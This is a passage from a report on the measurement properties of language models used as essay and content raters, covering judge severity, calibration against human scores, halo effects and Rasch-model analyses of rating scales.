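| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 |

The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, yet all 12 correlated similarly with the human scores, between .47 and .56. A judge's correlation therefore doesn't show how harsh it is. Switching judges from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would lower the average score by 133 points, which a school could mistake for a decline in its students' writing.

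Sunkavalli also used 1,400 English essays that pairs of trained raters had scored. On these, the models' severities varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters' did, though this comparison is rough because each essay had only two human scores. All 11 models were harsher than the human raters on average, which was visible only because the study used human scores as the zero point.

Calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that wrongly failed fell from 56 to 10 percent. But some judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and adding the same number of points to every score doesn't fix that. Asking a model to score each quality in a separate request halved the halo effect. This is a cheaper version of giving each quality its own rater.

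Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine language models on a scale built from 11,143 people's ratings of hateful social media comments. They kept the estimates of each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty from the human ratings, and estimated only the models' severity and use of the response options. In this study, a more severe rater needs stronger language before calling a comment hateful. In a set of 33 models, more capable models tended to be more severe (r = 0.52).

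They also found that ratings can agree well even when the scale works badly. The models' ratings of whether comments called for violence agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, but the models didn't use the five response options in a consistent order. For some options, the estimated threshold for a stronger response was lower than the threshold for a weaker one.

Sunkavalli cites a 2026 paper by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish that uses the Rasch model to correct human labels for rater effects before developers use them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one Rasch model to human ratings of summaries and another to ratings by language models. The ratings cover several qualities, each scored on a five-level scale.

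Separate models for people and machines could show whether machines reward length more than people do. That would be the case if the machines' estimates of quality exceeded the people's by more for long summaries than for short ones. As with the German trainee teachers and the TOEFL raters, this comparison would show only the difference in how much the two groups reward length.
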